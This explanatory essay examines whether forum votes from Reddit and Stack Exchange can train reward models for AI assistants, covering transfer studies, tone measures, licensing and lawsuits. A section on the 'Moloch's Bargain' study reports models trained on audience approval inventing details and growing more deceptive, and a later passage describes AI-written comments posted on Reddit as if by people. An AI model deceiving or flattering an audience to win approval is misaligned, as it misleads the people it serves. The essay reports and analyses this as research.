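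Anthropic studied assistant conversations the next year in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Paid workers chatted with language models and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. In a separate task, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. All of the reward models were pretrained on Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before learning from these choices, so we can't tell how much the votes contributed. The workers made about 160,000 comparisons in total, far more than the 5,000 at which Askell and colleagues had seen the benefit of such pretraining shrink.

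### Predicting votes on familiar and unfamiliar forums

A simpler test is whether a model can learn to predict the votes themselves. According to Stanford's dataset card, a language model called FLAN-T5-xl, after training on SHP, picks the preferred comment in 72–73% of new pairs from the same forums. The figure for individual forums ranges from 65% to 80%. (This covers only pairs short enough for the model to read in full.)

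People often disagree about which reply is better, so that figure is not as low as it may sound. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites earlier work in which raters agreed with one another 73% of the time about replies to general instructions and 76% about summaries. A large reward model that Bai and colleagues trained on 80,000 pairs predicted workers' choices of the more helpful reply with roughly 72% accuracy. So votes seem about as predictable as the choices of paid raters.

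The comparison is rough, because each SHP label combines many people's votes and should be easier to predict than one person's choice. Votes can also be predictable without being a good guide for assistants. For example, a model could do well on SHP by learning that a forum's users enjoy jokes.

Stanford's card warns that a model will do poorly on forums unrelated to the ones it learned from. Its example is a model trained on votes from a cooking forum and tested on votes from a car forum. The card gives no figures. Both forums are on Reddit, with the same voting buttons and human authors, so if preferences don't carry over between them, it is harder to expect them to carry over to people using an AI assistant.

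The model may instead have failed because it lacked the information about cars needed to identify a good answer, even if users of both forums valued the same qualities in answers. FLAN-T5-xl is small by current standards, and a larger model might do better.

Careless voting may be a smaller problem than it seems. Shen and colleagues deliberately reversed some of the labels in four preference datasets, none of them from forums. With 30% of the labels reversed, reward models still reached between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, depending on the model and dataset. The models' predictions moved closer to 50%, but the models usually still scored the right reply higher.

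Those errors were random, however, so the result is not evidence that consistent biases, such as the advantage of being at the top of the page, are harmless.

### Predicting what chatbot users choose

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Alibaba and Fudan University, is the most direct test of transfer. The researchers trained copies of the same 7-billion-parameter language model on 800,000 preference pairs from each of three platforms. They tested how well each copy predicted the choices of LMArena visitors, who compare replies from two AI models. The table also shows how often each copy preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one, averaged over five tests in areas such as mathematics and programming. ArmoRM, in the last row, is an existing reward model they included for comparison.

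| Training data | Matched LMArena visitors' choices | Preferred the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 62.1% |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9% | 62.0% |
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% |
| ArmoRM | 60.2% | 64.3% |

A model trained only on votes for answers that people wrote to each other predicted chatbot users' choices slightly better than ArmoRM did. A model trained on Reddit votes did only a little better than guessing.

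For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained a model of the same size on RLHFlow, a public collection of about 800,000 preference pairs, and it matched visitors' choices 65.5% of the time. Training on Stack Exchange votes produced about four fifths of that model's improvement over guessing, training on Quora votes about two thirds, and training on Reddit votes about a third.

Most surprisingly, a model trained only on votes from the mathematics forum predicted LMArena visitors' choices as well as one trained on votes from all of Stack Exchange, even though those visitors ask about many subjects. The model must have learned something that applies well beyond mathematics, perhaps that a good answer is complete and addresses the question.

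Wang and colleagues conclude that human preferences can transfer across subjects. Stanford's warning about cooking and cars suggests the opposite, but the two tests differ in several ways. Wang and colleagues used a larger and newer model, and users of different Stack Exchange sites may agree more about what makes a good answer than users of different Reddit forums do. Wang and colleagues also tested their model on chatbot users' choices, whereas Stanford predicted votes on another forum, which may reflect that forum's quirks. No one has established which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

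Reddit's poor result may not apply to SHP. Wang and colleagues took any two replies with different vote totals and labelled the one with more votes as preferred, regardless of which was posted first. SHP uses only pairs in which the later comment got more votes, and it comes from forums that Stanford chose for their helpful answers. A model trained on SHP might predict LMArena choices with more than 55% accuracy, but Wang and colleagues did not test one.

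Training on pairs with a clear winner made little difference, at least on Stack Exchange. A model trained on pairs that differed by only one or two votes matched LMArena choices 63.1% of the time, compared with 62.5% for pairs that differed by 11 or more. Narrow wins may contain many random errors, but Shen and colleagues found that reward models tolerate such errors well. However, according to Stanford's card, training on pairs with a score ratio of at least two improved predictions for its cooking forum. A gap of 11 votes can still be a small ratio if both answers are popular.

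Wang and colleagues removed the pairs in which an existing reward model disagreed with the votes, and the Quora-trained model improved on every test. The same filter notably improved the Stack Exchange model only on the tests with correct answers. They take this as a sign that Stack Exchange's votes were more reliable to begin with. But the filter keeps votes that agree with a model built for judging assistants, so it could help even if Quora's voters were sincere and just wanted something different from what that model rewards.

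### When more votes stop helping

Wang and colleagues used 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange and models of up to 72 billion parameters to test whether more votes keep improving predictions of what chatbot users choose. The predictions should keep improving if forum users and chatbot users want exactly the same things.

Training on more votes made the models better at spotting answers that looked good but contained errors or missed the question. The largest model also kept getting better at recognising correct answers. But the models stopped improving early, or got worse, at predicting the choices of LMArena visitors and trained raters, and the helpfulness judgements of GPT-4, an OpenAI model.

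The researchers attribute this mainly to style. Early in training, the model relied heavily on answer length. It was right about 82% of the time when Stack Exchange users had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of the time when they had preferred the shorter one. With more training, it improved on the second group without getting worse on the first. So it was learning to rely less on length, while LMArena visitors apparently still cared about it.

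When Wang and colleagues adjusted the scores for length and for formatting such as lists and headings, the largest model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one, as they had expected, but training on more votes still did not improve the scores. They do not explain why, but suspect that forum preferences conflict with chatbot users' preferences in ways beyond length and formatting.

Random disagreement among LMArena visitors would also limit how well any model could do. But it probably isn't the whole explanation, because models trained further on other preference data reached about 68%.

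We would expect this if preferences carried over only partly. A model would first learn what forum users and chatbot users have in common, such as a dislike of irrelevant answers. After that, it would mostly learn the forum's own tastes more precisely, which doesn't help it predict anyone else's. An assistant's developer might then do better to stop training on votes early and switch to other data.

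Votes were still useful as a first stage of training. Wang and colleagues trained 72-billion-parameter reward models on three other preference datasets, either directly or after training on the 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. Bai and colleagues' results did not include this comparison. The last two columns show how often each model matched LMArena visitors' choices, without the adjustment for style.

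| Second-stage dataset | Preference pairs | Without votes first | With votes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | about 7,000 | 62.2% | 65.5% |
| UltraFeedback | about 100,000 | 62.1% | 64.5% |
| RLHFlow | about 800,000 | 67.6% | 68.3% |

The gain was larger for the two smaller datasets, in line with what Askell and colleagues found. The 7-billion-parameter models also gained, but by less (between 0.5 and 1.8 points). Scores on most other tests improved too, though the largest models showed no consistent gain on safety.

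The votes also improved an assistant that Alibaba trained with one of these reward models. On the company's own tests, its score rose from 73.5 to 78.1 for creative writing and from 61.2 to 66.2 for following instructions. These tests followed a method in which an AI model judges the replies, so users might not notice the same improvement.

More votes improved predictions of visitors' choices only after a second stage of training. One possibility is that the model learns from votes to recognise qualities such as relevance and accuracy, and learns from the second dataset how much assistant users care about each. In the Bradley–Terry formula, it would learn to measure the features from forum votes and then correct their weights. The experiments don't test this directly, but it would explain why a second dataset of only 7,000 pairs was enough for the model to benefit from the 15 million Stack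 Exchange pairs.

Shen and colleagues' results also suggest that the relevance of data can matter more than its quantity. In their tests, 10,000 pairs from a safety dataset did better than 140,000 pairs from HH-RLHF.

### A forum's favourite answer against a machine's

Even a forum's top-voted answer may be worse than what an assistant could produce.

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer Reddit users' questions using a text-based web browser. The model first learned by imitating people who did the same task. The researchers then had it write several answers to each question and used a reward model to pick the best. People preferred the chosen answer to Reddit's highest-voted answer 69% of the time, and to answers by the people the model had imitated 56% of the time.

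We can use these two figures to estimate how the demonstrators would have done against the top Reddit answers. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 69% chance of winning is a lead of about 0.80 points, and a 56% chance is a lead of about 0.24. The demonstrators would therefore lead Reddit by about 0.56 points, and raters would prefer their answers about 64% of the time. This assumes that the raters used the same standard in both comparisons. If they did, most of the model's advantage over Reddit came from the approach it shared with the demonstrators, such as looking things up, and less came from having a machine write the answer.

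Reddit voters didn't have the model's answer to choose from, so the result doesn't show that they chose badly. To test the votes, the researchers would have had to ask the same raters to compare the top Reddit answer with a less popular one, as Kumar and colleagues did with advice on self-discipline.

Bai and colleagues made a similar comparison with assistant conversations. Their workers preferred the model's replies about 57% of the time over those of professional writers hired to play a helpful and honest assistant. They warn that this result may not reflect performance on real tasks. Still, an assistant that learns only to write like a forum's best commenters would probably serve its users less well than an assistant could.

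### One measure of tone for forums and chatbots

The tests so far show whether a model trained on votes predicts other people's choices, but not which features both the voters and those people like. In *HUMT DUMT*, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) measured one feature, human-like tone, the same way in forum comments and chatbot replies.

Their measure, HumT, relies on a language model's sense of who would be likely to say something. They put "He said", "She said" or "It said" in front of a text and had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, calculate how probable each combination was:

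HumT = log [ (probability of "He said" + text, plus probability of "She said" + text) / probability of "It said" + text ]

A positive score means the text sounds more like a person, as "Hello!" does, and a negative score means it sounds more like an impersonal source, as a piece of computer code does. Cheng and colleagues used only the first 300 characters of each text and averaged each probability over 100 runs.

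Four students who knew the project judged whether samples of text seemed to come from something human-like. They agreed well (κ above 0.6), and HumT matched their judgements better than chance. Texts with high HumT scores used more pronouns, especially "I", and more warm language. Texts with low scores were more analytical and used longer words.

Cheng and colleagues then compared preferred and rejected replies to the same messages in five datasets:

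| Dataset | Who wrote the replies | Who judged them |
|---|---|---|
| SHP | Reddit users | Reddit voters |
| HH-RLHF | Language models | Paid workers |
| UltraFeedback | Language models | An AI model |
| LMArena | Language models | Visitors to the site |
| PRISM | Language models | Study participants |

In all five, the preferred replies were less human-like on average. Reddit voters were judging other people and most of the other judges were rating machines, so this preference seems to carry over. This is evidence for the weakest form of transfer, in which people like or dislike the same feature in both settings, but it doesn't show that they care about tone equally in both.

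The differences were small. The largest was in PRISM, where the preferred replies were about 4% less human-like than the rejected ones. The paper explains this figure with average scores of 0.08 for preferred replies and 0.04 for rejected ones. Those scores would make the preferred replies more human-like, but they are probably swapped, since the paper's conclusion and examples all show the opposite. If so, the preferred replies were about 1.04 times as likely to sound like a person as like an "it", and the rejected replies about 1.08 times.

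Greetings may be an exception in PRISM. When people opened with something like "hello", the replies they preferred were about 3% more human-like than the ones they rejected, but this difference was not statistically significant. An exception would make sense, since someone who says hello would probably like a friendly answer. Cheng and colleagues contrast "Hi! How can I help you?" with "State your query."

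On LMArena, replies about life advice and creative writing were more human-like overall than replies about technology. The preferred replies were still less human-like than the rejected ones in all ten topics the researchers identified, although the difference for mathematics was not significant. In PRISM, they found no significant differences by gender, race, age or familiarity with language models.

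### Tone or substance

People may have preferred the less human-like replies for reasons other than tone. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to make some code run asynchronously. The rejected reply begins with an offer to help, while the preferred one starts listing ways to do it. In another, a user asks how old the chatbot is, and the rejected reply gives the chatbot's age as 30. Most people would reject these replies as unhelpful or untrue, even if they had no opinion about tone.

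Length may also have affected the result. Texts with low HumT scores tended to be longer, and length had the strongest association with ratings in PRISM. The comparison of average scores did not adjust for length. HumT scores also correlate with other impressions, including social closeness (0.87) and low status (0.80), so people might have been choosing replies that sounded more authoritative.

These doubts matter most for Reddit, where Movva and colleagues found that voters favour informality and jokes. Both findings can be true, because a joke doesn't have to sound like a particular person speaking. Voters might also like an informal tone but still prefer more informative comments, which tend to sound less personal.

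UltraFeedback adds little evidence because an AI model made its judgments. HH-RLHF is also less suitable, since most of its prompts are unsafe and people may judge a refusal differently from ordinary help. SHP, LMArena and PRISM therefore provide the most useful evidence about everyday questions.

Cheng and colleagues also trained a version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, on 500 pairs in which people had preferred the less human-like reply. They called the method DumT. The new version sounded less human and scored slightly higher than the original (0.70 compared with 0.65) on RewardBench, a standard test of how well models tell better replies from worse ones. A version trained on randomly chosen preference pairs scored 0.68, so ordinary preference training could account for much of the gain. That version also became less human-like, which fits the pattern in the preference data.

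The researchers then showed people the original and DumT replies to 500 messages, chosen because the DumT reply was noticeably less human-like. Three people judged each pair. The DumT reply won for 40% of the messages and the original for 36%, a difference that was not statistically significant. DumT won about 53% of the comparisons that had a winner, with a plausible range of 48% to 58%. People may therefore slightly prefer either version, but it is unlikely that they strongly dislike how human-like the original model sounds.

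The comments show why the result was so close. Some people preferred the original because it was friendlier or less robotic. Others found it wordy or "a bit too friendly", and one objected to an AI implying that it was sorry, "since they do not feel things". Forum readers would have no reason to make that last complaint about another person's condolences, so even if they and chatbot users both reject a human-like reply, their reasons may differ.

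Cheng and colleagues also tried instructing a model to sound less human. The replies were stiff and mechanical, and people disliked them. So people want some human-like tone, and a reward model that penalizes all of it would eventually steer an assistant towards replies that users find robotic.

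## Using social-platform data to align assistants

Forum votes predict some of what assistant users prefer, but they fail to predict the rest or predict the opposite. How much this matters depends on which parts of a thread a developer uses, since the question, answers and votes can each be used without the others.

### Five uses of a forum thread

The least risky option is to use only the forum questions, as prompts for the assistant to answer, because this doesn't rely on voters' tastes. However, people write to chatbots more curtly than to each other, and often ask them to rewrite a draft or make a picture. An assistant trained only on forum questions would get little practice with such requests.

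Training an assistant to imitate the answers is riskier, because it learns everything about them, including the anecdotes about old Hondas that the LIMA team had to filter out. Imitation also holds the assistant to the quality of the human answers, which GPT-4o and GPT-5 already beat in the study of advice on self-discipline. Forum answers are probably most useful when the writer knows something rare, such as how a discontinued boiler tends to fail. A developer can then keep the facts and have a model rewrite the answer.

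Forum votes have worked best as a first stage of training, before purpose-made data. In the WorldPM experiments, this first stage improved the largest reward models' predictions of chatbot users' choices by 0.7 to 3.3 percentage points. The votes don't need to be a perfect guide, because the later data can correct for forum users' tastes.

If social-platform votes supply the final reward, nothing corrects their biases. For example, if the reward model adds 0.4 points for a joke, reinforcement learning may teach the assistant to put a joke in every reply. The evidence doesn't support using votes as the final reward for a general assistant.

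Votes can also record one community's norms. If the moderators of r/AskHistorians wanted a tool to draft answers for their readers, the forum's votes would be direct evidence of what those readers value. The main uncertainty would be whether readers want the same things from a machine.

### Ratings collected for the purpose

The alternative is to pay people to judge an assistant's replies. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a dataset that NVIDIA built this way. They took messages that people had sent to ChatGPT, had two of 17 language models reply to each, and asked three to five annotators which reply was better and by how much. Annotators could search the web but not use a language model, and had to justify each choice in a sentence or two. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part.

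| | SHP | HelpSteer3-Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | 385,000 | 40,476, including some ties |
| Source of the questions | 18 Reddit forums | Conversations with ChatGPT |
| Writers of the replies | Reddit users | Language models |
| Judges | Anyone who voted | Paid annotators |
| What the judges recorded | Votes, combined into a net score | Strength of preference and a reason |

The smaller dataset has wider coverage in some ways. About a fifth of it is in 13 languages other than English, and another fifth is about code. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and software engineering experience to judge code, so they, like forum voters, were likely to know the subject. But a few thousand specialists cover a narrower range of hobbies and trades than Reddit users do.

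Cost is the obvious drawback. Three judgements per pair add up to more than 121,000, and annotators have to read about 6,000 characters for an average pair. If each judgement took ten minutes and annotators were paid $30 an hour (both invented figures), the total would be about $600,000.

The data fit an assistant much better than forum votes do, because people really sent the messages to a machine and the annotators compared machine-written replies. Reward models trained on the data scored about 10 percentage points above the previous best on two standard tests. However, the annotators, like most forum voters, were judging conversations they had not taken part in.

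The reported agreement between raters is also very high (κ = 0.89), but it overstates how much they agreed. Wang and colleagues calculated it after keeping only the three judgements for each pair that agreed most and removing pairs on which even those differed widely. This filtering removes careless answers, but it may also remove cases in which sensible people want different things.

### How to test and correct a source

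A developer doesn't have to choose between a large set of votes and a small set of ratings, because the ratings can show which parts of the votes to trust:

1. Choose forum questions that people might also ask an assistant, each with two comments that voters have ranked.
2. Show the same questions and comments to assistant users as replies from an assistant, and record which they prefer. Include some pairs that the assistant really wrote, in case people judge its usual style differently.
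3. Measure the same features in every reply, then fit Bradley–Terry weights to the votes and to the new choices separately.
4. Keep the features that agree, correct or drop the others, and test the result on pairs held back from the fitting.

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 such choices and gets these invented weights:

| Feature | Forum votes | Assistant users | Assistant users, rescaled | Decision |
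|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | Keep |
| Relevance | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | Keep |
| Warmth | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Cut to a quarter |
| Jokes | 0.40 | −0.30 | −0.20 | Reverse or drop |
| Personal stories | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Drop |

The weights on accuracy and relevance are both 1.5 times as large for assistant users, which could simply mean that their choices were less noisy. Dividing the assistant weights by 1.5 makes the two columns comparable. The main differences that remain are in the weights on warmth, jokes and stories.

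For example, reply P might have accuracy 1, relevance 1, warmth 2 and one joke, while reply Q has accuracy 2, relevance 2, and no warmth or jokes. With the forum weights, P scores 3.1 and Q scores 2.2, so P has about a 71% chance of winning. With the assistant weights, P scores 1.95 and Q scores 3.3, so P's chance falls to about 21%.

The developer can correct the forum score without throwing it away:

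corrected score = 1.5 × forum score + sum of (assistant weight − 1.5 × forum weight) × feature

The correction is zero for accuracy and relevance, −0.90 for each unit of warmth, −0.90 for a joke and −0.75 for a story. For P, this gives 4.65 − 1.80 − 0.90 = 1.95, as it should. This method allows a neural reward model to supply the forum score. The correction then adjusts the score only for the listed features and keeps whatever else the model learned from voters. If that includes other preferences specific to the forum, only the final test on new pairs will reveal them.

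Dropping the three disputed features is a cruder method but needs less data. The developer could select forum pairs so that warmth, jokes and stories are equally common in the preferred and rejected comments. With only accuracy and relevance left, P's chance would be about 25%, close to the right answer.

A thousand choices may still be too few. If only 100 of the pairs have a joke in one reply but not the other, the standard error on the weight for jokes is at least 0.2, so the true weight could easily be zero even though the estimate is −0.30. The developer would need about 400 such pairs to halve the error, and should choose them deliberately. Writing two versions of a reply that differ only in the joke would be better still, because otherwise the weight may reflect something that tends to come with jokes, such as a short answer.

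The last step should also include a reward model trained only on the 1,000 new choices. If a model that uses the corrected votes isn't more accurate than this one, the votes aren't worth using. The gains in the WorldPM experiments were at most about three points, so the test needs a few thousand pairs. With 300, the measured accuracy could be off by five points in either direction.

This procedure finds features that both groups like, but those features are not necessarily good for them. For example, forum voters and assistant users may both reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong.

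### Training a model to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens to honesty when a model learns from an audience's approval. They trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For social media, the training went like this:

1. The model read a news article and wrote two posts about it.
2. Twenty simulated readers, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, commented on the posts and picked one.
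3. The researchers trained the model to write posts like the majority's choice. In a version called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments.

They then tested each model on 1,024 new articles, products or candidates. GPT-4o checked the messages against the source for false or misleading content. The table gives the results for text feedback.

| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | False or misleading messages |
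|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

The models had instructions to stay truthful, but falsehoods increased in five of the six rows. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post said 80. In another, a sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, a detail that was not in the product description. The simulated audience judged only the messages, so an invented detail could make a message more appealing and no reader could catch it. Forum voters often can't catch invented details either.

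The paper's headline figures make the effect sound larger than it is. The "188.6%" rise in disinformation is Qwen's on social media, or roughly 49 posts in 1,024 instead of 17. That is a real increase, but most posts were still accurate. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing is Llama's, and amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024, which could easily be chance. (The abstract also sets it beside a 6.3% gain in sales that came from the other training method.)

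Llama wrote false social media posts less often as its win rate rose, so winning an audience doesn't always require dishonesty. Qwen's sales pitches became slightly more misleading but won almost no extra customers. Some of the changes may therefore come from further training of any kind. Comparing these models with a version trained on randomly chosen messages, like the one in Cheng and colleagues' experiment on human-like tone, would help separate that effect from the effect of training to win an audience.

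Real people agreed with the simulated audience in the one case the researchers checked. They compared pairs of product descriptions and chose the trained Llama's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly its simulated win rate. So the approval was probably genuine, and a developer who looked only at approval would have called the training a success.

### What an average score hides

The members of an audience also rarely all agree. For *ComPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of about 1.4 million preference pairs from 187 Reddit forums. They grouped forums that discuss similar subjects but have different values or rules. They followed SHP's rule about timing and required the preferred comment to have at least twice as many votes as the other. They then trained models with and without the forum's name in front of each question.

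Telling reward models which forum a comment came from hardly helped them predict votes. Without the forum's name, their accuracy was between 63% and 66%. Adding it raised accuracy by 0.1 percentage points for science forums and by 1.2 for forums on gender and sexuality. This could mean that related communities mostly like the same comments, or that the models were too weak to learn the differences.

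The forum's name had more effect on the replies a model wrote. When asked which of two replies would get more upvotes in a given forum, GPT-4 chose the one from the model given the forum's name over the one from the model without it 55% to 62% of the time, depending on the subject. When the researchers gave the model the wrong forum's name, its replies beat those written with the right name only 41% to 48% of the time. Human raters preferred the replies from the model given the name by 46.5% to 37.1%, and the rest were ties. The gap was widest for r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%.

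Many of these raters didn't belong to the forums, and all were guessing what would get upvotes. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn a community's tastes, but not that its members want an assistant to share them. A general assistant doesn't know which forum would suit its user. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that guessing someone's politics from a question and answering to match could reinforce what they already believe. They suggest combining community preferences with balanced answers and settings that users control. Using community votes makes most sense when people have knowingly chosen a community's tool.

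Averages can hide problems in the reward model too, because opposite biases can cancel out to give an overall bias score near zero. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) gave reward models a short context with two continuations, one that fitted a stereotype and one that went against it. The leading models scored the anti-stereotypical continuation higher for race and religion, but the stereotypical one higher for gender and profession.

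Across 24 reward models, those that scored higher on RewardBench tended to be better at avoiding stereotypes about race (a correlation of 0.56) and religion (0.52). For gender, the correlation was −0.37, which could be chance with so few models, but it gives no reason to expect a higher-scoring model to be fairer about gender. These models weren't trained specifically on forum votes, but Reddit's users are disproportionately male, so a developer who adds Reddit votes to the training data should test for such biases directly and not rely on a benchmark score.

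The test's wording also needs checking. One model seemed unable to tell acceptable actions from unacceptable ones, with 39% accuracy, but its accuracy rose to 99.6% after Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an instruction to the prompt.

### Should an assistant match preferences at all?

Better sampling and better weights only help if people's preferences are the right target. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that they are not, and that an assistant should instead meet standards suited to its role, much as we expect a doctor to follow the standards of medicine. The people affected by the assistant would negotiate and agree on these standards.

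Their argument starts from the fact that a choice doesn't show the reason for it. Someone may pick a reply because it is kind, because it is right, or because it is short and they are tired. People also form many preferences on the spot, from values that a single number may not capture. For example, there may be no fixed amount of kindness that makes up for a given loss of honesty. An assistant also affects people besides its user. In a dispute between flatmates, the reply that one of them prefers may be unfair to the other. On this view, people's ratings are still useful, but as evidence of whether a reply meets the standard.

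The best reply is that someone has to set the standards. A company that writes them can present its own tastes as the duties of a good assistant, and if the public negotiates them, people are still expressing preferences, now about rules. Users' choices at least provide a check on whoever writes the rules. Naveed and Fain's "objective" assistant followed a sensible-sounding standard of accuracy and respect, but people found it less respectful than the default.

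This shows that a developer needs preferences, but not that an assistant should always give the preferred reply. People's preferences about rules can differ from their preferences about replies. Someone may enjoy hearing that they were right to shout at their flatmate, and still not want the flatmate's assistant to flatter the flatmate in the same way. Flattery loses much of its appeal when people are asked to choose one rule for everybody's assistant. But asking them to choose doesn't settle what to do when they disagree about the rule, as PRISM's participants did about whether an AI should seem human.

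Votes on the forum r/AmITheAsshole are a poor predictor of what the person in the dispute wants to hear, but they may be better evidence of what a fair adviser should say, because the voters gain nothing from the verdict. However, the voters have usually heard only one side, and nobody chose them to represent anyone.

### Licences, lawsuits and consent

For years, developers could collect forum data for almost nothing. In 2024, Reddit and Stack Overflow both made deals with Google and OpenAI. Reddit's were reportedly worth $60 million a year each, according to Sherwood News' *Reddit bounces on report that it's in talks with Google, OpenAI*. That is about a hundred times the invented cost figure for HelpSteer3, but it buys continuing access to posts, not just a set of votes. Reddit later sought new terms, with variable prices and measures to encourage AI users to contribute to the site. It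 announced no new deals in its summer 2026 results, and its shares fell 21%, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026).

Free access to Reddit data is shrinking. Reddit plans to close its older public data service in March 2027 but keep its existing agreements, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026). Researchers without a licence already depend on old copies of the data. The ComPO dataset, for example, uses a copy from April 2023, described in its paper as the last licensed public collection.

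Reddit is also suing companies that it says took its data without permission. It accuses Anthropic of copying posts with bots and training Claude on them. Reddit sued under California law for breach of contract and four other claims (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*). Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really about copyright. In March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent it back to the state court in San Francisco, without deciding whether Reddit's claims are valid. Her order matters to other developers because fair use, the defence that helped AI companies in cases about books, applies to copyright claims but not to claims that someone broke a website's terms.

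A second lawsuit concerns posts taken from Google's search results. Reddit says that SerpApi, which copies those results and sells access to them, supplied Reddit posts to the AI search company Perplexity. In July 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan let most of the case go ahead, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit* reports that the case was still running in the autumn, when Perplexity gave up trying to use a law firm that had once represented Reddit.

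A licence from a platform may make it lawful to use posts and votes, but it doesn't establish that the people who wrote and voted agreed to that use. Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, points out that Reddit's users, not Reddit, hold the copyright in their posts. Someone who upvoted a recipe in 2019 was telling other cooks that it worked, whereas a paid annotator knows what the ratings are for. When Stack Overflow announced its deal with OpenAI, some contributors tried to delete or deface their own answers, and the site restored them. Deleting a comment may not remove its influence from a model already trained on it.

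### Posts that people did not write

Upvotes may no longer reflect what people like from one another, even when the data is properly licensed. In 2024 and 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted more than a thousand AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, one of the four forums that supply over half of SHP. Readers who upvoted the comments believed a person had written them, and some were written in the voice of someone with relevant experience, such as a trauma counsellor.

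SHP should contain few AI-written comments, because it uses posts from before 2023 and ChatGPT was released only at the end of November 2022. Newer votes are harder to interpret. Rubin and colleagues' experiments suggest that if readers mistake an AI-written comment for a person's, their votes would overstate how much they'd value the same sympathy from an assistant. If readers suspect that a machine wrote the comment, they may vote it down because it was passed off as a person's, even if they would have welcomed the same words from an assistant identified as such.

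One advantage of AI-written posts as training data is that they resemble the replies a reward model will have to judge. If the posts were honestly labeled, a developer could use this resemblance by comparing votes on human and machine comments in the same thread. Without labels, more recent data aren't necessarily better. People who want upvotes can also have a model write whatever tends to win them, and before any voter sees them, some of those comments will have gone through the kind of selection that El and Zou simulated.
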